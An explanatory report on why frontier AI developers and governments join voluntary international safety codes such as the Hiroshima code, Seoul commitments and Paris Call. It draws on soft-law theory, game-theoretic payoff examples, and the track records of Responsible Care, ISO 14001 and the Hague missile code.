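# Securing participation in voluntary international codes for frontier AI developers

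## What voluntary AI codes ask and what counts as taking part

Voluntary AI codes are written commitments about how to develop artificial intelligence safely, which companies or governments accept although no court can enforce them. Governments and international bodies have produced a series of them since the autumn of 2023. Many concern frontier AI developers, the companies or institutes that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. These few developers work in a handful of countries, but people almost everywhere use their models or are affected by them. The convener of a code has to persuade a company to accept it, and often the company's government too, whereas a legislature can impose a rule on a company that objects.

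AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the definition of "frontier" AI that sixteen developers accepted in May 2024, which covers general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because this standard is relative, a developer can fall outside the category if its models don't improve while others' do. The definition doesn't need amending each time a better model appears, but it includes no test of capability, so informed people can disagree over whether a particular company belongs.

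A voluntary international code is a written set of commitments, open to parties in several countries, that creates no legal duty by itself. A legislature may later make a statute less demanding for companies that follow the code. An adherent is any company, government or organisation that formally accepts a code, whether the code's term for this is signing, endorsing or subscribing.

### What the clauses commit companies to

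The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* as "voluntary guidance" consisting of eleven actions. Under Action 1, organisations should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, with internal and independent external testing that includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its failures. The listed risks range from help with chemical or biological weapons to models that copy themselves. Under Action 3, organisations should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" on every significant new release, including red-teaming results and the system's main limitations.

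The code usually uses the verb "should" and often repeats the phrase "as appropriate". Each company decides which of its releases are significant and which information is meaningful. An outsider can confirm that a report exists, but would struggle to prove that one with little detail falls short of Action 3.

The Seoul commitments go further. Companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. This document sets out which risks a developer tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. Under paragraph II, each company has a moral but not a legal obligation to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Under paragraph IV, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

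Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk lies below them. Although the commitment reads as a promise to abandon a product, a developer that sets its thresholds high enough will never have to do so. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would do disproportionate harm. The deadline is the most useful part for outsiders because they can check whether a framework with thresholds exists by a known date.

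The choice of verb matters in all of these texts. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text of the Paris Call, which governments and companies signed together in November 2026. In it, developers "commit" to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, but they only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards and the importance of addressing it.

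### Why governments choose a code over a treaty or a law

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three properties of international rules. Obligation means the parties are legally bound. Precision means the rule defines the required conduct unambiguously. Delegation means third parties have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Each can vary independently. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is binding and precise but delegates little, whereas the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. Hard law is high in all three properties, or at least in obligation and delegation, and soft law covers the weaker combinations.

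On this scale the Hiroshima code has no legal obligation, low precision and almost no delegation, although its drafters promised to work on monitoring tools. The Seoul commitments score somewhat higher on precision and about the same on the rest. These scores don't measure how demanding a text is. Abbott and colleagues note that a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty. They also leave compliance out of their definition, so that one can still ask whether harder law changes how parties behave.

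Unlike a voluntary code, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* calls it the first legally binding international AI treaty. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Council adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. By 11 February 2025 it had thirteen signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. A state that signs a treaty normally has to ratify it before being bound by it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. Companies cannot become parties to the convention.

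Joining the Seoul commitments required far less. Sixteen developers had accepted them by the time they were announced on 21 May 2024. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, which the British government recorded by updating a document (MLex, 2025). The companies made the commitments directly rather than through their governments, and no parliament had to vote.

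National law applies to every company within its jurisdiction, whether or not the company agrees, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A voluntary code isn't limited to one jurisdiction, but it applies only to organisations that agree to it. The G7 governments treated their own code as a stopgap, calling on organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" regulation.

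Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the scholars behind the three-part scheme, give the standard account of why governments so often settle for soft law. In their account, as Ku and Diehl (2009) summarise it in *International Law*, hard law makes commitments more credible. Abbott and Snidal also argue that soft law is easier to agree on, requires states to give up less sovereignty and leaves room for compromise between parties who want different things. It also suits uncertain situations, because parties can revise a soft text once they know more.

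Soft law is easier to revise than a treaty, which matters a great deal for AI. A threshold set by treaty in 2023 would have reflected the dangers of that year's models, and amending a treaty is slow. The case for soft law looks weakest on credibility, because a developer that holds back a profitable model loses revenue immediately and has only its rivals' promises that they would do the same.

In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the Paris Call. But he said that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work", because it has not worked before. His complaint is partly about obligation, but a good part of it is about delegation, since no one has the job of checking. A code can provide for checks without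 becoming law. Abbott and colleagues list arrangements with low obligation and moderate delegation, such as the UN body that followed up Agenda 21, the non-binding programme from the 1992 Rio environment conference. Governments could give an outside body a similar task under an AI code, if the companies gave it access.

### Four degrees of taking part

A headline that a company has "joined" or "backed" a code can describe very different kinds of participation: attending or endorsing, signing, reporting, or changing conduct.

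Parties commit to the least when they only attend a meeting or praise its outcome. King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026, and Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped develop them, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) printed a friendly comment that an OpenAI executive supplied for the launch. Helping to draft a text or praising responsible development falls short of formally accepting the text. This loose kind of endorsement also differs from endorsement under the Hiroshima code, which means formal acceptance and so belongs with signing.

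Signing attaches a developer's name to a specific text, as when the French developer Mistral AI signed the Paris Call. Even then, sources can disagree on the number of signatories. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies, while BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments and ten companies. The call remained open to new signatories, which could explain why the Dutch list has more governments but not why it has one fewer company.

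Reporting means telling others what a company has done about its commitments. A company reports under the Seoul commitments when it publishes its safety framework, and under the Hiroshima code when it publishes a transparency report. Outsiders can then compare this evidence with what the company promised, although the evidence comes from the company itself.

Changed conduct is the hardest to establish. At the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* recounts a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the British AI Safety Institute that access. Access alone would not prove that the agreement caused it, since a company may promise to do what it was going to do anyway. The evidence has to include some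 idea of what the developer did before the code, or would have done without it.

These degrees need not come in order. A developer can refuse to sign and still publish a framework, perhaps because its customers want one. The tests for governments are different. Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Call, has no frontier model to test or shut down, so it would change its conduct by keeping the promises policy makers made in the Call, such as offering whistleblowers a confidential channel and protecting them from retaliation.

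### Coverage

The number of adherents is easy to report and easy to misread. A better measure of a code's reach is its coverage, the share of all frontier AI development that its adherents carry out:

coverage = frontier development by adherents ÷ all frontier development

In a hypothetical year, developers use 100 units of computing power to train frontier models. Companies in country A use 65 units, those in B use 25, those in C use 6 and those in D use 4. Sixty states, including C and D but not A or B, sign a first code. Its coverage is (6 + 4) ÷ 100, or 10 per cent, because the other fifty-eight signatories have no companies training frontier models. Only A and B sign a second code, and its coverage is 90 per cent.

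Suppose that the largest company in A, which uses 40 units, signs the first code although its government will not. Coverage rises from 10 to 50 per cent. That company is a key party, meaning a developer or government whose absence leaves a large part of frontier development outside the code. The fifty-eight are states without a leading developer. Their signatures can still matter because they may use frontier models, host the data centres or suffer the harm, but outreach (the organised work of bringing in new adherents) could add fifty-eight more states like them without raising coverage.

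Coverage also depends on the degree of participation. If companies with only 15 of those 50 units ever publish a report, coverage is 50 per cent for signing and 15 per cent for reporting. Coverage based on government signatures should be lowered further, because a government's signature on a declaration does not bind the companies on its territory. Measuring coverage by the number of frontier models or by spending, instead of by computing power, could also give a different share.

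Around sixty countries signed the closing declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). China signed, but the United States, home of OpenAI and Anthropic, did not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call of 2026, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not done so when BetaKit reported on it. The Paris Call's coverage figure would be quite different depending on whether one counted governments or companies.

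### The codes side by side

The series began with the G7 code, which AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (2023) dates to 30 October 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain published that November. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration. At Seoul, governments adopted their own text alongside the companies' commitments. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces that text, and Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* reproduces the Paris statement of 2025, whose signatories commended both earlier summits. Later government declarations include the G20's Carolina Principles. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the White House accord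 and the pledges of Chinese developers each came from a single jurisdiction.

| Code | Date | Convener | Who may join | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | G7 | Organisations developing advanced AI, private or public | Eleven actions, including risk testing and public reports |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | United Kingdom | Governments | Responsible development and joint work on safety research |
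| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | United Kingdom and South Korea | AI developers | Risk thresholds, a published safety framework, no release above the thresholds |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | United Kingdom and South Korea | Governments at the summit | Further talks on governance for safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | February 2025 | France | Governments | Transparent and sustainable use of AI |
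| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | France | Governments and companies | Common evaluation methods, disclosure of known risks, incident reporting |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | King Charles, with the Ditchley Foundation | AI companies and others helped draft them | Ten principles, including prudence at the frontier and fair sharing of benefits |

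## Why developers and governments join, and what an absence costs

A safety code for frontier AI has the features of what economists call a public good. Adherents do the testing and reporting and sometimes accept delays, while everyone benefits from any resulting safety, including developers that refuse to join. A convener therefore has to give each party some reason to join. AI codes are too new to provide much evidence about which reasons work, but economists and political scientists have studied the same problem for decades in environmental treaties and industrial codes of conduct.

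### What companies stand to gain and lose

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) treats a voluntary programme as a club. Members pay to produce something that benefits everyone, such as cleaner air, and in return they get a club benefit, an advantage that outsiders don't share. A gain that a company could get on its own, such as lower costs from wasting less material, gives it no reason to join. In most programmes without government backing, the club benefit is reputation. Customers, neighbours and regulators can't see most of what goes on inside a plant, and membership gives them an easy way to tell careful companies from careless ones.

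Reputation becomes a weaker reason to join as membership grows. Potoski and Prakash point out that membership no longer sets a company apart once every company belongs. This is awkward for the convener of an AI code, who wants every developer to join. The last holdout would earn little praise for joining, although it might attract considerable blame for staying out.

Companies also join to protect their whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how this happened in the American chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. That decade included the Bhopal disaster, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association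 launched a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

King and Lenox found that the companies in the programme tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more than other companies of similar size in the same business. Heavy polluters gain most from the advice shared in such a programme, and from being able to point to their membership after an accident. If the same reasoning applies to AI, the best-known developers would sign early, along with some of the less careful ones.

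Fear of legislation is another motive. Nick Basta, writing in the chemical trade press, mentions the view that the industry acted "to head off an avalanche of regulation". But if a code prevents a new law, companies that stayed out are spared it too. Jennifer Nash observes that firms can enjoy many of a trade association's collective benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without belonging. A company that wants to avoid regulation therefore has good reason to want a code, but only a weak reason to join it unless the company is so prominent that the effort would fail without it.

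A company can also gain an advantage over its rivals by influencing a code's text. Multinational corporations played a large part in developing ISO 14001, the environmental management standard that Potoski and Prakash studied. A developer that helps to write a safety code can steer it towards what it already does and leave its rivals with the cost of changing.

Joining has administrative costs. In the early 2000s, a company paid between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility to set up an ISO 14001 system and have an outsider audit it, and an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated about $1 million for large facilities. Joining can also create legal risk, because an audit may reveal violations that a regulator then punishes. About 25 US states protected companies that promptly disclosed and corrected the violations their audits found. Potoski and Prakash found no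 evidence that facilities in these states joined more often, but facilities that government inspectors visited more often were more likely to join.

The audit fee would be trivial for a frontier developer, but holding back a model while a rival sells its own would be a serious loss. If the company broke its published commitments, an opponent might also quote them against it in court. A code's organizers can offer legal advantages in return for joining, as the European Union does with its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

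### What states without a leading developer stand to gain and lose

A state without a leading developer has no frontier model to delay, so it gives up little by signing. In return, its officials may get a role in drafting the text, contact with the agencies that test models, and perhaps training or money. Some governments will sign because others have. In his 1999 article *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, lists this wish to conform among the forces that push countries towards agreements that everyone joins.

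A state stays out mostly because it has little reason to join. Safer models protect its citizens whether or not it signs, and its signature won't change how a developer abroad behaves. A small ministry may have better uses for its staff than more meetings. The government may also dislike endorsing rules that richer countries wrote, or worry about putting off a company it hopes will build a data centre there.

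Conveners of environmental treaties have used payments to address this kind of indifference. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, rich countries compensate poorer ones for the cost of complying. According to Barrett, the payments made joining attractive to poor countries, and the problem then became getting rich countries to pay. He also thinks the payments made it fairer to threaten outsiders with trade restrictions, since some of them had little interest in the problem. An AI code that offers states nothing for joining relies on their goodwill.

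### A worked example with five developers

Suppose that five developers of equal size can join a code. Joining lowers a developer's payoff by 3, but each member's precautions raise every developer's payoff by 1, including its own, because an accident anywhere would hurt them all. If *n* developers join, each member's net payoff is *n* − 3 and each outsider's is *n*.

| Adherents | Each adherent nets | Each outsider nets |
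|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | none outside |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | none inside | 0 |

If all five join, each nets 2. If one leaves while the other four stay, it saves the cost of 3 and loses only the 1 that its own precautions were worth to it, so it nets 4. A developer gains 2 by leaving, however many others adhere. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if all five reason this way, each nets 0, although each would have preferred 2.

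Suppose adherents also receive a club benefit, an extra amount *b* that outsiders can't get. Staying in the full code then yields 2 + *b* and leaving yields 4, so staying is the better choice when *b* is above 2. This holds whether the benefit is easier legal compliance, government contracts or a better reputation with customers.

Besides free-riding, an absent rival may release models sooner and take customers from the developers that hold theirs back. If each of the four remaining adherents loses 2 as a result, each nets 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, which is worse than having no code. Any of the four would get 3 by leaving too, so the code unravels. To keep all four in, the club benefit would have to exceed 4, twice the threshold when everyone takes part.

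Conveners can also write a minimum-participation rule, under which the commitments take effect only once specific parties, or enough parties, have joined. Suppose the code lapses unless all five developers adhere. A developer that leaves then gets 0, because its departure voids the code, and one that stays gets 2, so staying is the better choice even without any club benefit.

The minimum-participation rule works only if the other four developers would let the code lapse when one stays out. If the absent rival takes no business from them, the four would net 1 each by carrying on, so they have a reason to waive the rule. A developer that foresees this will leave and collect its 4. If the rival does take their business, the four would net −1 each by carrying on, so their threat to let the code lapse is believable. Competition therefore undermines an ordinary code but strengthens one with a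 minimum-participation rule.

A threshold of four out of five is less brittle than a threshold of five, which gives every developer a veto, including one that would rather have no code at all. But it leaves room for one free-rider. If exactly four developers join and lose no business by doing so, each is needed to meet the threshold and prefers a payoff of 1 from staying to 0 from leaving, while the fifth gets 4 without joining.

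The example is simplified. Real developers differ in size, and the absence of a key party harms the others far more than the absence of a small laboratory. Some of the business that adherents lose presumably goes to the absent rival, which makes leaving worth more than 4 and raises the club benefit needed to prevent it. The example also treats adherence as all or nothing, whereas a real company can sign and then comply only partly. It omits governments, which may reward domestic companies for joining or pressure them to stay out. Nobody knows the true costs and benefits well enough to fill in the table.

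The five also begin with a finished text. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states must first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then enforce it. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time makes enforcement easier, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But it also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with them for longer. A minimum-participation rule probably strengthens this incentive to hold out, because a party whose signature is essential can demand concessions in return.

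### Agreements that have to enforce themselves

No court or police force can make a country stay in a treaty against its will. Barrett therefore asks which agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, given what everyone else is doing. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models of such treaties. In both, when many countries share the resource, a treaty achieves little more than they would achieve without one. Frontier AI looks more promising than the climate in this respect because it has few leading developers. But Barrett argues in a 1999 article that full cooperation may be out of reach once three or more parties can renegotiate. It is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free-riders there takes penalties so severe that nobody believes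 the others would impose them.

Barrett separates compliance, which means keeping one's promises as a member, from participation, which means being a member at all. A country that withdraws no longer has promises to keep. The worst thing a member could credibly do is act as if it had never joined, and a treaty that can deter this can deter smaller breaches with smaller penalties. Negotiators should therefore ask how to keep parties in before they argue over targets. Barrett accused the drafters of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases of arguing over targets first. By January 2000, 84 countries had signed it and only 22 had become parties. The drafters of a voluntary AI code face the same problem more acutely, since a company can usually leave just by announcing it.

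The Montreal Protocol is Barrett's example of a treaty that did deter countries from staying out. Its parties threatened to restrict trade with countries outside it in the chemicals concerned and in products containing them. Trade restrictions hurt the countries that impose them, so such a threat is normally not credible. But the parties feared that production would move to outsiders, which gave them a reason to carry out the threat. The same logic makes the minimum-participation rule believable in the example of the five developers. It doesn't apply everywhere, and Barrett later warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that potent trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. Governments could in principle deny contracts or market access to AI developers outside a code, but companies would then have good reason to doubt that the code was voluntary.

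Conveners who cannot punish absence can still get wide participation by asking for less. Barrett calls the result a consensus treaty, in which everyone joins and free-riding takes the form of promising too little. He argues that such a "broad but shallow" agreement can do more good than a "narrow but deep" one when wider participation lowers the total cost of the effort, as with cutting greenhouse gases. For AI, the better choice seems to depend on which developers pose the danger. A demanding code that only three developers accept may be worth more than a mild one with sixty signatories if those three are far ahead of the rest, but it leaves most of the danger in place if any of a dozen developers could cause a catastrophe.

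### Why good compliance can be a bad sign

Most countries keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without any threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this doesn't show enforcement is unimportant, because governments choose which treaties to write and tend to write ones they can keep. They were responding to scholars who had concluded that enforcement hardly matters and that clearer texts, technical help and openness are enough. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more in a district that has cut rehearsals than in one that hasn't, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

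Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth of cooperation, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating and the heavier the punishment must be to deter it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Sustaining a cut of 5 per cent requires the threat of two periods of retaliation against cheating, and even a threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

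The cases that Downs and colleagues assembled mostly fit their argument. Countries around the Mediterranean reached a consensus on pollution by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased. Oil tanker operators ignored international limits on discharges at sea for years. Compliance became almost perfect after governments instead required special ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port, and began detaining ships, which cost operators about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues give the Montreal Protocol less credit than Barrett does, because most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it. They concede that new ideas, technologies and prices have produced more cooperation than enforcement has, but no government knows how to bring those about when it needs them.

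The difficulty applies to AI codes and to the scores that outside researchers have given companies on their pledges. A high score may mean only that the drafters asked for little.

Downs and colleagues suspected a trade-off between how many states join an agreement and how much it demands of them. Agreements that demand a lot often have few members, perhaps because it makes sense to leave out states that would often need to break the rules. They said they did not know whether one must really choose between solving a problem and building a large community of states.

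### Two industrial codes with opposite results

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets, as AI developers do in their safety frameworks. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox remark that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each year the company assessed itself and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association took this approach partly because competition law limits how far rivals may jointly punish one another.

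King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the emissions that American law requires plants to report. The data covered 1987 to 1996, including years before and after the launch. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and product would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. They then compared how much members and non-members improved each year. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the plants.

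Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between individual companies, a method that relies only on the few that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not improve its members' emissions. The gap may have other explanations, such as members reporting their emissions more scrupulously at the start and so looking dirtier than they were.

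Potoski and Prakash found a more encouraging result for ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To gain a certificate, a facility must review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. Their sample contained 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air law, of which 151 had certificates by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in breach of that law.

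Simply comparing certified facilities with the rest would mislead, because facilities choose whether to join. Those with middling compliance records were the most likely to join, while those that always or never obeyed the law mostly stayed out. Potoski and Prakash therefore modelled the decision to join first and then estimated the effect of joining, allowing for past violations, inspections and size. They estimated that certification cut the time in breach by about 7 percentage points, or some 25 days a year. The reported averages differ by only about four days a year, with certified facilities in breach 11.4 per cent of the time and the rest 12.5 per cent. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the statistical adjustment, though several other versions of the model gave results in the same direction.

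The two studies' results probably differ because of auditing. An ISO 14001 facility faces an outside audit every year to keep its certificate, whereas a Responsible Care company assessed itself. Potoski and Prakash offer this explanation as a conjecture, supported by managers and regulators who told them that audits discouraged shirking. The studies also measured different things, emissions in one and compliance with the law in the other. That difference is probably not the whole explanation, because Prakash and Potoski's later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, found that ISO 14001 members on average also pollute less.

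Sanctions explain less of the difference, since ISO 14001 has no formal penalties either. But an auditor who withholds a certificate takes away the club benefit, which may be penalty enough. King and Lenox point to a third programme with firmer backing, run by the American nuclear power industry. The industry's institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that a code needs sanctions in the hands of "informed outsiders", people independent enough to judge a company and close enough to know what it is doing.

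### What an incomplete code can still do

Defenders of weak or partial codes argue that they can spread norms, inform regulators and grow stricter. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and the electricity and paper industries had copied it. King and Lenox also found that the American chemical industry improved faster after 1990 than before, and that the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. One explanation they offer is that the code drew attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, measuring only members' conduct would miss part of a code's effect.

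The evidence on how regulators treat membership is mixed. Nine American environmental officials told Potoski and Prakash that they took ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment, but one added that few regulators would give a certified facility an automatic pass. King and Lenox warn that a common code can also be a "smoke screen" that makes all companies look alike. Without one, they argue, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, which helps outsiders identify the bad ones.

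Some agreements have clearly become stricter over time. Countries renegotiated the Montreal Protocol several times in its first decade. World trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, although Downs and colleagues stress that governments also made retaliation against violators far easier at the same time. In the chemical industry, the trade association told its critics that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. The changes came about thirteen years after the launch, and the research behind them depended on emissions figures that the law required every large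 plant to publish.

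## The Hague missile code and the Artemis Accords

Well before anyone proposed non-binding rules for AI, governments had written them for other technologies that few states possess. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 covers ballistic missiles, and the Artemis Accords of 2020 cover the exploration of the Moon and beyond. Both attracted dozens of states with no ballistic missiles or lunar programme of their own, but China joined neither.

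### What subscribers to the Hague Code promise

The Code grew out of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a restricted group of states that coordinate their export controls on missile technology. Its members wanted a second text that any state could accept. NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*, a chronology by an American non-profit, shows the draft softening as more governments joined the talks. By February 2002, "obligations" had become "general measures", and "incentives" had become "cooperation". China, India, Israel and Pakistan attended the talks in Madrid that June, but none was among the 93 states that subscribed in November.

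The final text of the Hague code appears in the Acronym Institute's *Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct Launching Conference, The Hague, November 25-26*. Subscribers promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Each year they declare their policies on missiles and space rockets, and how many of each general class they launched the year before. They also notify one another before each launch, giving the class of rocket, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction. The code covers space rockets because their technology is so similar to that of missiles that a space programme could hide a missile programme.

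The Code bans no missiles, and no one verifies member states' declarations. A state joins by sending one diplomatic note to the Austrian foreign ministry, the Code's secretariat, according to the Foundation for Strategic Research's *Welcome Package* (2024). The foundation is a French think tank that the European Union pays to promote the Code, so its favourable judgements warrant some caution.

The promise of restraint meant little from the start. At the launch John Bolton, then an American under-secretary of state, said the United States did not read it as limiting steps needed for national security. He also reserved the right to launch without notice in wartime. The absence of some states did not worry him, because he thought it better to know which states were prepared to live under the Code. But subscription was a poor guide to that, since Libya was one of the 93 subscribers and Bolton,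 in the same speech, named it among the countries violating the treaty against biological weapons.

### Many members, few of them with missiles

The Code had 128 subscribers by early 2008 and 143 by February 2020. São Tomé and Príncipe joined in August 2023 and Qatar in March 2024, bringing the total to 145, and it was still 145 in August 2026.

Most subscribers to the Hague Code have no ballistic missiles to declare. In *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Brockmann and Héau count at least 27 states with ballistic missiles in 2022. Even if all 27 had subscribed, 116 of the 143 subscribers would have had none. China, Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and Israel have not subscribed. All of them except Iran have nuclear weapons, so the Code includes five of the nine nuclear-armed states: the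 United States, Russia, Britain, France and India.

Membership in the Hague code is also lowest in the Middle East, where missiles are an especially pressing concern. As of August 2023, only 3 of the region's 15 states had subscribed, compared with all 48 in Europe and 42 of 53 in Africa (Brockmann, *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles*).

### Twenty years of outreach

The Code's chair rotates each year, and whoever holds it is expected to seek new subscribers. The Code has no permanent staff to recruit them. The Philippines, as chair, held a seminar in Manila for Asian states in 2005. Morocco's chairman promised to promote the Code in the Middle East and Africa, and his Bosnian successor promised to do so in the Organization of Islamic Conference and the Non-Aligned Movement. A chair can reach governments that might distrust an invitation from Washington or Brussels. But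 each chair serves for only a year, so in May 2026 the subscribers set up a "troika" of the past, present and next chairs (Uruguay, Jordan and Ghana) to provide some continuity, according to the Foundation for Strategic Research's *HCoC Newsletter* (2026).

Subscribers also put a resolution supporting the Code to the UN General Assembly, usually every two years. The first, in 2004, passed by 161 votes to 2 with 15 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2024) passed by 172 to 2 with 10 abstentions. Voting for the resolution is even easier for a government than subscribing, and more than twenty states that voted in favour in 2024 had not subscribed. In 2022, the Central African Republic became the first subscriber to vote against the resolution.

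The European Union has paid for much of the rest since 2008. Its sixth grant provides about €1.1 million over roughly three years for the French foundation's work, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision in support of the Hague Code of Conduct* (2025). The *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists regional seminars, expert missions and research papers among the activities. France has also invited diplomats from countries inside and outside the Code to its spaceport in French Guiana.

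This work seems to have had some effect in Africa, which supplied five of the six newest subscribers as of 2023. A seminar in Abuja in June of that year drew over 100 participants from at least 12 African states. São Tomé joined about six weeks later, though the timing doesn't prove that the seminar persuaded it. The foundation also sent an expert mission to the United Arab Emirates in 2022, but Qatar is the only Middle Eastern state to have joined recently. Outreach works best on governments that have no strong view and nothing to give up, and few of those were left to recruit by 2020. The Hiroshima code's Friends Group, made up of governments that support the G7's AI text, draws on much the same kind of state.

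### Whether subscribers reported

Outsiders cannot calculate how many subscribers to the Code report as promised, because submission rates are confidential. The available information comes from leaks and from people who help run or promote the Code.

Only about a third of subscribing states filed an annual declaration in 2005, according to *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022). Russia complained in the following years that about half filed nothing. The share filing rose to more than two thirds within a few years of 2005, after members introduced a "Nil Form" on which a state without missiles or rockets could say so briefly. The form sensibly reduced the work for small ministries and made participation look better, but most of the extra declarations came from states with nothing to declare. Maitre and Meyzonnade call reporting by states that do have missiles or launchers "perfectly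 satisfactory", but they give no figures for those states and write for the foundation that promotes the Code.

Launch notifications matter more, since a government that sees an unannounced missile on its radar may fear an attack. The two largest missile powers both fell short on them. Russia began sending notifications in 2004 but stopped on 1 January 2008. The United States sent annual reports but no launch notifications, because it had tied them to a joint warning centre with Russia that the two governments never opened. Citing foreign officials, the Arms Control Association's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices* reports that Russia stopped because other members were not sending notifications and had refused its proposal to make reporting more optional, which Russia said might attract China, India and others.

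Officials who spoke to the association expected countries such as France, Japan and Britain to keep following the code. They worried more about countries that had not joined, which would have less reason to join a code that its two biggest members ignored.

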